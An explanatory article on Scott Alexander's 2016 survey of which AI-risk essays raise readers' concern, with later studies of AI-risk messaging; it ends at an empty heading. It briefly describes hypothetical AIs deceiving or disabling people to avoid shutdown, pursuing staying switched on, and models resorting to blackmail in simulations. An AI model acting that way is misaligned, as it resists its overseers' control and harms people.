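# Scott Alexander's 2016 experiment on which AI-risk essays change readers' minds

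## September 2016: why the essays were tested, and how

The AI Persuasion Experiment was an online survey that the American blogger Scott Alexander ran in September and October 2016. He wanted to know whether reading an essay about the dangers of artificial intelligence makes people more worried about them. Each participant read one of five texts, four about AI and one about something else, and rated their concern on a scale from 1 to 10. Average concern rose by about half a point.

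Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under a pen name, ran the survey on his blog, Slate Star Codex, where he wrote long essays on medicine, psychology, politics and, fairly often, AI. His readers were far from representative of the public, and many came from the circle around LessWrong, a forum that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had started. Alexander reported his findings on 24 October in a post titled *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. By his count, only about 2% of participants had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and 60% said they were at least pretty familiar with it.

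"AI risk" here means the danger that advanced AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. A general reader in 2016 was likely to connect the idea with *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. In a review article also titled *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) wrote that Bostrom thought advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and that governments should regulate its development heavily, perhaps leaving it to a small set of approved researchers. The *New Yorker* ran a long piece on Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), whose subtitle presented utopia and destruction as the alternatives. In a lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) called Bostrom's book a best-seller and listed Elon Musk,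 Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking among its admirers.

Bostrom's warning sounded strange even though it had famous admirers. Alexander himself, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), described Bostrom as having gone out on a limb with a "crazy-sounding warning". The usual illustration, a very capable machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, did not help. The machine works out that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it deceives or disables them and then turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. The story relies on what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal, so a more intelligent machine is not necessarily wiser or kinder. Plenty of intelligent people find this hard to accept, and much of the writing about AI risk is meant to persuade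 them.

Alexander announced the survey on 22 September in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*. He explained that he had been trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk, but many already existed, and he ought to find out whether any of them was better before pushing his own. He also wanted to know whether persuasive essays really work and whether anyone can measure their effect. To pick the best essay he had to compare AI essays with one another, but to learn whether essays work at all he had to compare people who had read one with people who had not. The second difference is usually easier to detect, because competent essays on the same subject may differ very little in their effect.

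### The five texts

Tim Urban's "The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence", from the popular blog Wait But Why, is the breeziest of the five, with cartoons, photographs and many graphs. Urban imagines bringing a man from the eighteenth century into the present, where the shock might kill him, and jokingly calls that much change a "Die Progress Unit". He uses this example and the film *Back to the Future* to argue that progress speeds up, so AI may reach human level sooner than people expect and then go well past it.

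Alexander's own entry was a draft of his Superintelligence FAQ, which answers a sceptic's questions one at a time. He names well-known people who worry about AI and gives examples of instructions that go wrong, such as an AI that is told to cure cancer and does so by killing everyone. He also categorises the possible speeds of development. A fast takeoff is a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within a short time, which Alexander described as days or weeks in the draft but as up to a year in his survey question. The draft's claim that superintelligences lack common sense unless people give it to them puzzled readers, who wondered how a machine could outwit humanity without any. Alexander clarified in the comments on Slate Star Codex that such a machine could easily tell you what a sensible human would do, but would have no reason to do it.

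Lyle Cantor's "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI" is more sober than the other essays. Cantor estimated that it was about a fifth as long as the others, and said he had written it so that readers wouldn't wonder whether he was crazy. He states a claim, raises the most common objection, answers it, and moves on to the next claim. He treats the orthogonality thesis as the main hurdle for readers. The prose is academic. One reader thought it would suit a good popular science or philosophy magazine, and another stopped reading in the second paragraph.

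Michael Cohen wrote "Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" partly because he was dissatisfied with Urban's essay, which had introduced him to the subject. He told readers of Slate Star Codex that its exponential curves had put him off, though it did persuade him to spend another hour reading. He said he aimed for more rigour in his own essay. It opens with extinction as the expected outcome, then describes in some detail how a superintelligence might cause it, partly by hiring people who would have no idea whom they were working for. Jokes and pictures break up the text, which came to 19 pages when one reader pasted it into a word processor. Cohen's website also had replies to common objections. Alexander left these out because the links would have identified Cohen, so participants read a weaker case than visitors to the site did.

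The fifth text was the physicist Sean Carroll's "Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation", which was 733 words long by one participant's count. Carroll sets out and then disputes the argument that advanced civilisations will probably run many simulated worlds, so simulated people will outnumber real ones and we are probably simulated ourselves. Alexander chose the piece because it has nothing to do with AI risk, but a couple of readers reported that it had nudged their view of AI anyway.

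The four AI essays differ in length, tone and line of argument, so if one had clearly persuaded readers more than the others, Alexander would have known which link to send people but not why it worked.

### From the surname to the follow-up

The announcement had two links to Google survey forms, one for people whose surnames began with A to M and one for those with N to Z. Alexander welcomed everyone, especially people who thought AI risk was stupid. By one commenter's count, 3,627 people took part.

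Both forms began with questions, including some about background, such as whether the participant had read Bostrom's book. About half the participants also answered the main questions about AI at this stage, as a pre-test. Everyone then went to the essay that matched the last digit of their birth date, read as much of it as they wanted, and answered the main questions as a post-test. Alexander told people they could stop reading whenever they got bored, because holding a reader's attention is part of what makes an essay persuasive. People who stopped halfway still answered the questions, so the results describe the effect of sending somebody an essay, which is somewhat different from the effect of reading it to the end.

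All the answers were ratings from 1 to 10. Alexander had chosen one question in advance as his main measure, or primary outcome: "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" Others followed the steps of the argument:

- How likely are we to invent human-level AI before 2100?
- How likely is it to become superintelligent within 30 years, and within one year?
- How likely is a superintelligent AI to turn hostile to humanity, if nobody makes a particular effort to prevent it?
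- How likely is a hostile superintelligence to defeat humans?

In October, about a month after the reading, Alexander asked the participants to answer again. The same commenter counted 2,347 people in this follow-up. Attrition, the loss of participants between surveys, was about 35%.

Carroll's essay served as a placebo. Suppose that readers of another essay rate their concern half a point higher, on average, after reading than before. The essay may have caused all of this before-after change, but some of it may come from spending half an hour answering questions about whether machines will wipe out humanity, which could make anyone a little more nervous. People who read Carroll answered the same questions and also read something, so any effect of the questionnaire itself applies to them too. If their ratings after reading average 5.2 and the other group's average 5.6 (invented numbers),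 the difference from control is 0.4, which is a better estimate of the other essay's effect than the before-after change.

The comparison works only if the groups were alike to begin with. If Alexander had let people pick their essay, worried readers might have picked the one that looked most alarming. Random assignment prevents this, and the last digit of a birth date is a decent substitute because nobody chooses it and being born on the 14th rather than the 16th is unlikely to affect anyone's opinion of AI. People also remember their birth dates, so Alexander could sort returning participants into the right groups even if they had forgotten what they read.

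The groups were not quite equal in size, at least if "birth date" means the day of the month. (One participant recalled a sorting by birth year.) The digits 0 and 1 cover seven days, because of the 30th and 31st, and every other pair covers six. Over an ordinary year that gives:

| Last digit | Text | Birthdays in 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Urban, "The AI Revolution" | 78 |
| 2 or 3 | Alexander, Superintelligence FAQ (draft) | 72 |
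| 4 or 5 | Cantor, "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI" | 72 |
| 6 or 7 | Cohen, "Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" | 72 |
| 8 or 9 | Carroll, "Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation" | 71 |

Urban's essay should therefore have had about 21% of the readers and each of the others a little under 20%. The larger group makes the average for Urban's essay slightly more precise but doesn't bias it.

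### Who took the pre-test

Alexander gave only half the sample a pre-test because he was afraid of demand effects, in which people change their answers because they have guessed what the experimenter hopes to find, not because they have changed their minds. A person who has just answered 5 and then reads an essay plainly meant to alarm knows that a higher number would count as being persuaded. The fear was reasonable, since one participant told Slate Star Codex that he had deliberately chosen his second answers with his first in mind, to show how far his views had moved. People who skipped the pre-test had no earlier answers to adjust, so Alexander could compare the two halves to see whether the pre-test had distorted the later answers.

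Alexander did not announce how he chose which half of the participants took the pre-test. Judging from participants' comments under the announcement on Slate Star Codex, he almost certainly used the surname split and put the pre-test only on the N–Z form. DonBoy, from the second half of the alphabet, remembered identical questions before and after the essay and guessed that this was the purpose of the split. Another participant, who tried the second form, reached 1-to-10 ratings about five questions in and quit. Said Achmiz saw none of his pre-essay questions again after the essay, and could not see how such a survey would measure persuasion until he looked at the other form. Daniel H, from the first half of the alphabet, compared the two forms and found only one difference.

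Alexander says about half of participants took the pre-test, but a commenter's surname figures suggest that only 37% should have. The commenter calculated that about 63% of Americans with one of the thousand most common surnames fall between A and M. However, those surnames cover only about 40% of the population, not all of Alexander's readers were American, and "about half" is imprecise. Surnames also correlate with ethnic background, so they assign people less randomly than birth digits do. This doesn't affect the comparison between essays, because birth digits determined which essay people got within each form.

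### Recognition and reading

Alexander hosted all five texts on his own site and removed the authors' names, so that people would judge the writing rather than the writer or the page design. This mattered more than usual because he had written one of the texts himself, and his readers had come to the blog because they liked his work. Afterwards 67% of participants said they had no idea who had written their essay, 23% had a vague guess and about 10% were fairly sure. Urban's essay was the easiest to identify, since some captions and links still led back to Wait But Why. The instructions also gave participants a clue to the essays' purpose by mentioning a control group. Many of Carroll's readers realised that they were in it, though some people told Alexander they could not work out what the essay had to do with AI.

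70% said they had finished their essay, and another 22% said they had read at least half. Alexander had some doubts about these figures, remarking in the comments on Slate Star Codex that a lot of people could apparently read a 20,000-word essay in ten minutes. Some participants admitted to skimming, which one reported as reading the whole essay and another as reading more than half. Carroll's 733-word placebo probably also inflated the completion rate. If the 70% covers all five groups, and everyone who received the placebo finished it, then only about 63% of the people who received an AI essay finished theirs.

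## October 2016: what the results showed

Average concern about AI risk, the primary outcome, was 0.5 points higher after the reading than before. All five groups, including the placebo group, ended up with averages between 5 and 6. Alexander reported on Slate Star Codex that the difference between the AI essays and the placebo was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The differences among the four AI essays were not significant, so he could not tell which persuaded people best.

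Alexander had worried that the pre-test would distort people's later answers, but he concluded that it hadn't. He wrote that people who took it changed in the same ways as people who didn't. The second group answered only once, so their change couldn't be measured. Presumably he meant that both groups gave similar answers after reading. He then pooled the two groups, so the 0.5 seems to be everyone's average after reading minus the pre-test average of the half who took it.

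### Half a point more than what?

The 0.5-point rise is the change from before reading to after, and it appears to cover all five groups, because Alexander described it as the rise among people "overall". In his conclusion, he used the same figure for the effect of reading an AI essay. Comparing AI-essay readers with the control group measures that effect more fairly, because it excludes any rise the placebo readers also showed.

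Alexander never gave the difference from control as a number. His post shows the group averages only in a chart. He warned readers that he had cut its vertical axis short, which makes the gaps look bigger than they are. All five averages lie between 5 and 6, so the difference must be less than one point.

The AI essays' effect could be somewhat larger than half a point or a good deal smaller, depending on how much the placebo group's average changed. Suppose, for illustration, that the placebo group made up a fifth of the sample. If its average did not change, the other readers' average must have risen by about 0.63 to bring the overall rise to 0.5, and the difference between the groups would also be 0.63. If the placebo group's average rose by 0.2, the others' rose by about 0.58, and the difference would be only 0.38.

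UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since used the fairer measure in three experiments on whether chatbots can change people's opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The researchers compared the ratings after the conversation with those of a control group that had not had a persuasive conversation, although they could have reported the before-after change.

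### How many people moved

Averages can hide people who move in opposite directions. One participant, who said Alexander's essay had made him less worried, asked how common this was. A reader who signs as PedroS replied in the comments on Slate Star Codex with percentages for each text:

| Text | Moved towards concern | No change | Moved away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 63.5% | 29.3% | 7.2% |
| Alexander | 63.4% | 32.1% | 4.5% |
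| Cantor | 61.9% | 33.6% | 4.5% |
| Cohen | 64.3% | 31.4% | 4.3% |
| Carroll (placebo) | 50.4% | 44.1% | 5.5% |

At face value, about 63% of the people who were given an AI essay became more concerned about AI risk, but so did half of those who read about simulated universes. The AI essays would then have raised concern in only about 13 more people per hundred. Few people in any group became less concerned. PedroS had expected Urban's essay to put off far more readers than it did, given how many had complained about it.

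PedroS did not say which question he used or how he computed the figures, and there is reason to be suspicious of them. In the placebo group, they show nine people raising their answer for every one who lowered it. People who answer the same question twice without changing their minds will sometimes pick a different number, but they should lower their answer about as often as they raise it.

The table is also hard to reconcile with an average rise of 0.5. Participants answered in whole numbers, so everyone who moved up moved at least one point. Across the five groups, about 61% moved up and 5% moved down. If they had all moved by exactly one point, the average rise would be 0.56, and Alexander mentions people who jumped by three points or more. An average of 0.5 would therefore require large drops among the few who moved down.

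A simple spreadsheet mistake could explain both oddities. About half the participants had no pre-test rating, and a spreadsheet that subtracts an empty cell treats it as zero, so everyone without a pre-test would seem to have become more concerned. This is a guess, and it is more consistent with Alexander's statement that about half of participants took the pre-test than with the surname figures, which suggest that fewer did. If 45% of each group had no pre-test and are removed, about 10% of the remaining placebo readers became more concerned, 80% did not change and 10% became less concerned, as expected from an essay with no effect. Among the remaining readers of the AI essays, the figures are about 33%, 57% and 9%.

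If the guess is right, the placebo had almost no effect, and the difference from control is at least as large as the before-after change. If it is wrong, most of the apparent persuasion happened without an AI essay. Either way, the AI essays beat the placebo and had very similar results, so the table is more reliable for comparing groups than for counting how many people were persuaded.

If Carroll's essay made people less worried, the AI essays would also look more effective by comparison than they were. One reader in the placebo group commented under the Slate Star Codex announcement that the essay had lowered their estimate of AI risk by a lot. Another said it had introduced them to a new argument for why humans may be unable to simulate human-level intelligence. These two comments don't show how the essay affected its readers on average.

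### The steps of the argument

Alexander also gave averages for the five secondary questions:

| How likely is it that ... | Pre-test | Post-test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| we invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 | +0.2 |
| it becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 |
| it becomes superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 | +0.4 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 | +0.4 |
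| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 | +0.3 |

All the changes other than zero were significant. They are before-after changes, and Alexander gave no separate figures for the placebo group here.

Alexander read the questions as a series of claims that all have to be true before AI risk is worth worrying about. Readers gave the lowest ratings to the claims that human-level AI will arrive this century and that takeoff will be fast. He found this "kind of encouraging", because the argument can hold without either. AI could arrive after 2100, or take decades to become superintelligent, and still be dangerous. He had expected more opposition to the claims that AI will eventually become superintelligent and that a war with it would go very badly for humans.

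Multiplying the ratings as if they were percentages, with 5.9 becoming 59%, shows roughly how much the weak links lower the probability of the whole argument. The method is crude, both because it multiplies averages and because the ends of the scale meant only "very unlikely" and "very likely". Using the post-test ratings and allowing 30 years for superintelligence, the result is 59% × 73% × 68% × 71%, or about 21%. If superintelligence has to arrive within one year, the result drops to about 15%. The pre-test ratings give 18% and 12%, so several small shifts in the same direction would have made the whole argument noticeably more likely in readers' eyes.

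Alex Mennen, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, objected to treating the one-year question as a test of belief in fast takeoff. Mennen thought a fast takeoff likely but had still given a low rating, because it might require abilities well above human level. AI could then take several years to get from human level to that threshold before improving rapidly. Another commenter, roystgnr, suggested why this might happen. The first human-level AI might need one of the world's ten largest supercomputers, at a running cost of tens of thousands of dollars a day. To improve itself quickly, it would have to do far more research than all human experts combined, which would be unaffordable until computing became perhaps a hundred times cheaper. He guessed that this would take about a decade.

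Alexander's survey question defined a fast takeoff by the time since human-level AI, so Mennen did doubt it by that definition. But someone who expects a sudden jump after a slow start has much the same worry as someone who expects the jump immediately, so the 4.8 probably understates how many participants took a sudden jump seriously.

The chain doesn't fully determine how worried people are, either. A commenter found four people in the data who gave a 10 to human-level AI before 2100, to hostility and to human defeat, but only a 1 or 2 to overall concern. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because the question about hostility didn't take prevention into account, and these people may have expected somebody to step in. The question also covered AI "in conflict with human interests", a phrase that Alexander dropped from his summary, so a participant could give it a high rating without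 imagining a machine that hates us.

None of the AI essays was clearly better than the others at any particular step of the argument. This surprised Alexander, because the essays focused on different steps. He wondered whether people who become more worried in general raise all their ratings, whichever claims they have just read about, but the data were too noisy for him to tell.

### Newcomers and old hands

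Alexander had hoped to learn which essay worked best on people new to AI risk, but his participants included very few. He looked instead at the 38% who had only "a little familiarity" with the topic, about a thousand people by his count. Their concern rose by 0.8 points. Alexander judged that this wasn't very different from the average of 0.5, given the smaller sample, and concluded that newcomers were no easier to persuade.

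The average rise of 0.5 covers the whole sample, including the 38% with little familiarity with the topic, who rose by 0.8. The other 62% must therefore have risen by only about 0.3, and this is the figure to compare with the newcomers' 0.8. These averages suggest that newcomers are easier to persuade, but the difference could still be noise, since Alexander didn't report how widely the answers were spread.

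People who knew less about AI risk also had more room to become concerned, because they tended to start out less worried. Familiarity and concern had a correlation of 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This doesn't show that learning about the subject makes people worry. As Alexander pointed out, people who think something matters are more likely to study it. Others may have read one article, found it silly and never read another.

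### A month later

About two thirds of the effect remained among the participants who returned for the follow-up. In the comments on Slate Star Codex, Alexander said the average had risen by about 0.5 points and then fallen by about 0.2, which is consistent with two thirds given the rounding. Every AI essay group remained significantly more concerned than the placebo group. Participants with little familiarity with the topic seemed to follow the same pattern, though their results were noisier.

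The effect of Cantor's essay fell the most. Alexander called the drop anomalous and attributed it to noise. A commenter, Sonata Green, pointed out that Cantor's group was now further from the other AI groups than from the placebo group, and asked how the larger gap could be noise when the smaller one was significant.

With groups of similar size and answers about equally spread out, this would indeed be strange. A possible defence is that Alexander had planned from the start to compare the AI essays with the placebo, but picked out Cantor's essay only after seeing that it had done worst. One of four essays has to come last, so a gap noticed for that reason needs stronger evidence than one he set out to test. Alexander didn't make this argument, and he didn't publish the test results that would settle the matter.

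### Which essay to send

Alexander concluded that reading a long essay on AI risk had changed people's overall opinions by about half a point, with no major differences between essays. He wrote that, at least in this area, "there might be a modest but useful effect from trying ..."

He did recommend Urban's essay, while admitting that he had no firm results to support the choice. He ruled out his own because its readers were somewhat underrepresented among those whose concern had risen by three points or more. He ruled out Cantor's because of the drop over the month, which he had just attributed to noise. Of the remaining two, some participants had said that Cohen's repelled them, and Urban's seemed pretty good. At the risk of overinterpreting noise, he concluded that "you might as well just send people theirs".

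Each of these reasons is weak. When a reader congratulated Alexander on beating Urban, he replied that his essay had done slightly better on one measure and worse on others, that the difference was not significant, and that the participants were "heavily selected for liking my writing". Cohen asked where the complaints about Alexander's essay were, since the ones he had seen were about Urban's. One reader said he had put his complaints in the survey's free-text box, and Alexander had removed those answers before publishing the data. In PedroS's table, for what it is worth, Urban's essay drove away the largest share of readers.

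Cantor's essay was also much shorter than the other three, and immediately after the reading it had done nearly as well. Alexander didn't consider this advantage, but someone who wants to persuade a busy friend might reasonably send that essay.

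## 2017 to 2026: later tests of AI-risk messages, and how far the experiment was used

Alexander hoped to survey his readers again after a year. A commenter on Slate Star Codex, suntzuanime, had suggested that people may endorse a claim more readily when a text is clearly trying to convince them of it, and that leaving out the pre-test would not prevent this. Alexander answered that after a year people would have forgotten which essay they had read, so politeness would not affect their answers. Two readers told him they expected to remember. Alexander does not seem to have run the second follow-up, so nobody knows how much of the essays' effect lasted beyond the first month.

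Other people do not seem to have used the results much either. In 2023 a LessWrong user, Yanni, asked who was testing public messages about AI safety. One person suggested Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI, and a survey by Vael Gates and Collin Burns, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). Another named a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of extinction risks, as the only one they knew of. Neither mentioned Alexander's experiment, although it had several times as many participants as those two studies combined and had run on a blog that many LessWrong users read. The results may have been neglected partly because Alexander published them as a blog post, a few charts, and spreadsheets that he called "chaotic and confusingly-labeled", which gave researchers little to cite.

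Alexander returned to persuasion in a 2017 essay, "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons". He wrote that no single moment had ever changed his mind on anything important, and that many separate things had each moved him a fraction of the way. A shift of half a point per essay would fit this view, but he does not cite the experiment there.

Alexander had tried to compare introductions to AI risk using data, but people also kept writing new ones and judging them by impression. *Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe*, a post about its writer's own introduction, calls that essay plausibly the best one for at least some people and asks readers who disagree to explain why.

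### Does it matter which text people read?

Two tests from around the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 seemed to find clearer winners than Alexander had. Both are now out of date, because AI and people's experience of it have changed so much since then.

Gates and Burns asked 28 researchers who had published at the main machine-learning conferences to rate each piece of introductory material from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative. They rated a blog series by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, highest and pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith lowest, though people already worried about AI tended to admire those pieces. In written comments, the researchers often complained about philosophy and speculation, and asked for evidence and for the views of other AI researchers.

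These ratings don't show whether anyone changed their mind. One reader of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's series spends little time on AI risk, and that an article on an unrelated subject could have won. Carroll's essay on simulated universes, for example, might have done well.

The Existential Risk Observatory's first study measured how an article or video changed the views of 500 American and Dutch residents. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023 the Observatory surveyed another 350 Americans, in seven groups of 50, and added a question close to Alexander's primary outcome, asking them to rate their concern about extinction from AI from 0 to 10.

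| Article or video | Rise in concern | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 1.5 | about 8 |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 1.5 | 9 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 1.3 | 9 |
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1.3 | 11 |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | 1.3 | about 4 |
| Fox News article | 0.9 | about 4 |
| Fox News video | 0.7 | about 8 |

The Observatory attributes the results to trust in the outlet. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the top-ranked outlets, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. But the Fox video, which ranked last on concern, did about as well as *The Economist* on participants' estimates of the chance of extinction. The video also showed the White House responding to worries about AI, so its low score for concern may have little to do with Fox.

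The groups are also too small to give a reliable ranking. If individual changes in concern had a standard deviation of 2 points (an assumption, but not an extreme one), the difference between the averages of two 50-person groups would have a standard error of 0.4. The gap between first and last place is 0.8, or two standard errors, and chance could easily produce a gap that large between the best and worst of seven groups.

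The average rise across the seven items was about 1.2 points, more than double Alexander's 0.5. Most participants were probably new to the subject, which may explain some of the difference. But the Observatory had no control group, so the questionnaire itself may have produced part of the rise.

The nearest thing to a repeat of Alexander's design came later, from Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Each read one of four texts, assigned at random:

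- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell that summarises the fears about AI
- Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"
- a *WIRED* article on AI misuse that never mentions extinction, as a baseline

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The readings had limited and broadly similar effects. Alexander also found no clear difference between his essays, but Field's result only weakly supports that finding. Field had only about 28 people per text, compared with Alexander's roughly 700, and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

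### Newcomers at Harvard

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. Among participants, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that communicators should start with the basic concepts. That may be right, but as in 2016, people may have read about AI safety because they were already worried, and Field's sample included professional safety researchers, who are both worried and well read.

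A better test is to give newcomers and experts the same argument and see whose views change. Kestin and Soares did this at Harvard on 11 March 2026 and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, and he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

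About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carry on largely unimpeded. Participants picked one of seven probability ranges, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. The overall average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
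|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern resembles Alexander's result, a 0.8-point rise among people with little familiarity with the topic and about 0.3 among everyone else. His newcomers may have moved more only because they had more room to rise. That is a poor explanation for the Harvard result, because prior familiarity there had no significant correlation with the first estimates.

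Two others remain. People who have just heard a speaker argue for an hour that AI may kill everyone may feel some pressure to raise their number, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, and newcomers may feel it more. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just learned a lot could have decided in hindsight that they had known only a little. That would put the most impressed people in the "a little" row, however much they had known before.

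The event had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and the result in the bottom row depends on two experts who lowered their estimates. So I would not read much into the experts' result, but newcomers' views have now shifted more than other people's in two quite different audiences.

### What one sitting can do

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether people see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms, for instance as "crafting" content. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans without a computer-science background one of four neutral packets of articles, with or without such language. A fifth group read a "Doomsday" packet, which the researchers included to check that a single sitting could change opinions at all. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks,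 a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and an Anthropic report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations.

Hou and colleagues tested everyone's comprehension and dropped people who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. This left 815 participants, 97 of them in the Doomsday group. Their study therefore came closer than Alexander's to measuring a text's effect on people who had read it.

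Doomsday readers' rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, while the ratings in the four neutral groups rose by 0.05 to 0.13. The fall was a tenth of the scale's range, compared with about an eighteenth for the half-point effect in Alexander's experiment. Because the questions differ, this comparison shows only that a short packet can have an effect at least as large as his essays had. Doomsday readers' trust in safety testing also fell.

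Comparing Doomsday readers with the neutral groups reverses the apparent effect of the warnings on the question closest to AI risk, loss of human control. Doomsday readers' agreement that humans may lose control of AI fell by 0.14 points, a change Hou and colleagues judged inconclusive. But they had used different questions before and after, and agreement fell more in the neutral groups, by 0.29 to 0.75 points. If a higher number means more agreement, as the wording of the scale suggests, Doomsday readers ended up 0.15 to 0.61 points more worried than expected from the changes in the neutral groups.

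The human-sounding language made little difference. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. This could explain why Alexander's essays did equally well, since they all made much the same case in forms ranging from cartoons to academic prose.

### After a month

The best evidence on how long persuasion lasts comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports the experiments mentioned in the previous section, in which 19 language models held more than 91,000 conversations with British adults. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), on the 2024 US presidential election and a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelics, about a third of the effect remained.

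At those rates, about 0.2 points of Alexander's half-point change would have lasted, and he reported about 0.3. Long essays may have a more lasting effect than short chats. His returning participants had also spent the month as readers of a blog that often discusses AI, and about a third of the original sample never came back. I therefore trust the lower figures more as a guide to how much of the change lasts in a stranger.

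A conversation with a chatbot was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static 200-word text. That text is much shorter than any essay in Alexander's experiment, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than Urban's essay. UK AISI adds that the most effective persuasion took place in long, information-dense discussions, and that it's unclear whether people would choose to have them.

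### Extinction or jobs?

All of this assumes that campaigners should try to make people worry about catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say they think that most of the time campaigners shouldn't. They want public pressure for AI regulation, including rules that would reduce the risk of extinction, but argue that talk of extinction has failed to create that pressure.

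Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. First, people avoid reminders of death and defend themselves against them. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unreal. Third, people engage most with things they can relate to their own lives, and they can't do this with a machine takeover. If the second reason is right, Urban's essay was at a disadvantage, since so much of it is about accelerating progress. The researchers acknowledge that they borrowed these explanations from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the same mechanisms operate in the case of AI.

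In October 2025 they ran their own test, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set as a reason to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. Existential risk came last overall, and was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups.

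This method ranks messages well, and the result is fairly consistent across groups. But some theme has to come last, even if all six would move people. A message about extinction could raise concern by a full point and still rank below one about children. The test doesn't measure views before and after, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind, and it doesn't record whether anyone signed anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly received message, about an AI therapist, lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme.

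The focus groups also fit the argument poorly, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The argument also assumes that action on everyday harms will help prevent extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about, say, chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also help against catastrophe, but they concede that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

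Some of the replies from people who prefer to state the extinction case directly answer a different complaint, that dramatic warnings distract the public from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a Zurich digitalisation initiative, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK, and found that concern about current problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* uses the finding to defend warnings of extinction, and stresses that Hoes could hardly have been biased in favour of such warnings, since she called them "sci-fi doom". If worries about AI don't crowd each other out, campaigners can talk about extinction without making the public less concerned about jobs, but that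 doesn't mean talking about extinction gets anybody to act.

The Harvard event bears more directly on the dispute. Trippenbach and colleagues had singled out the phrase "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as one that most people would probably dismiss after the first shock. Soares gave a talk based on the book of that name, and none of the 15 people with little familiarity lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares conclude that direct engagement with the arguments is most likely to move newcomers. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and the dispute is mostly about people who had not.

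I suspect both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different tasks. A single sentence has to catch the attention of someone who is thinking about other things, so a sentence about jobs or children has an obvious advantage. An hour's talk or a long essay can explain why a strange claim might be true. Alexander's experiment is evidence only about these longer explanations, and only for an unusually willing audience.

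### How many people think of AI unprompted

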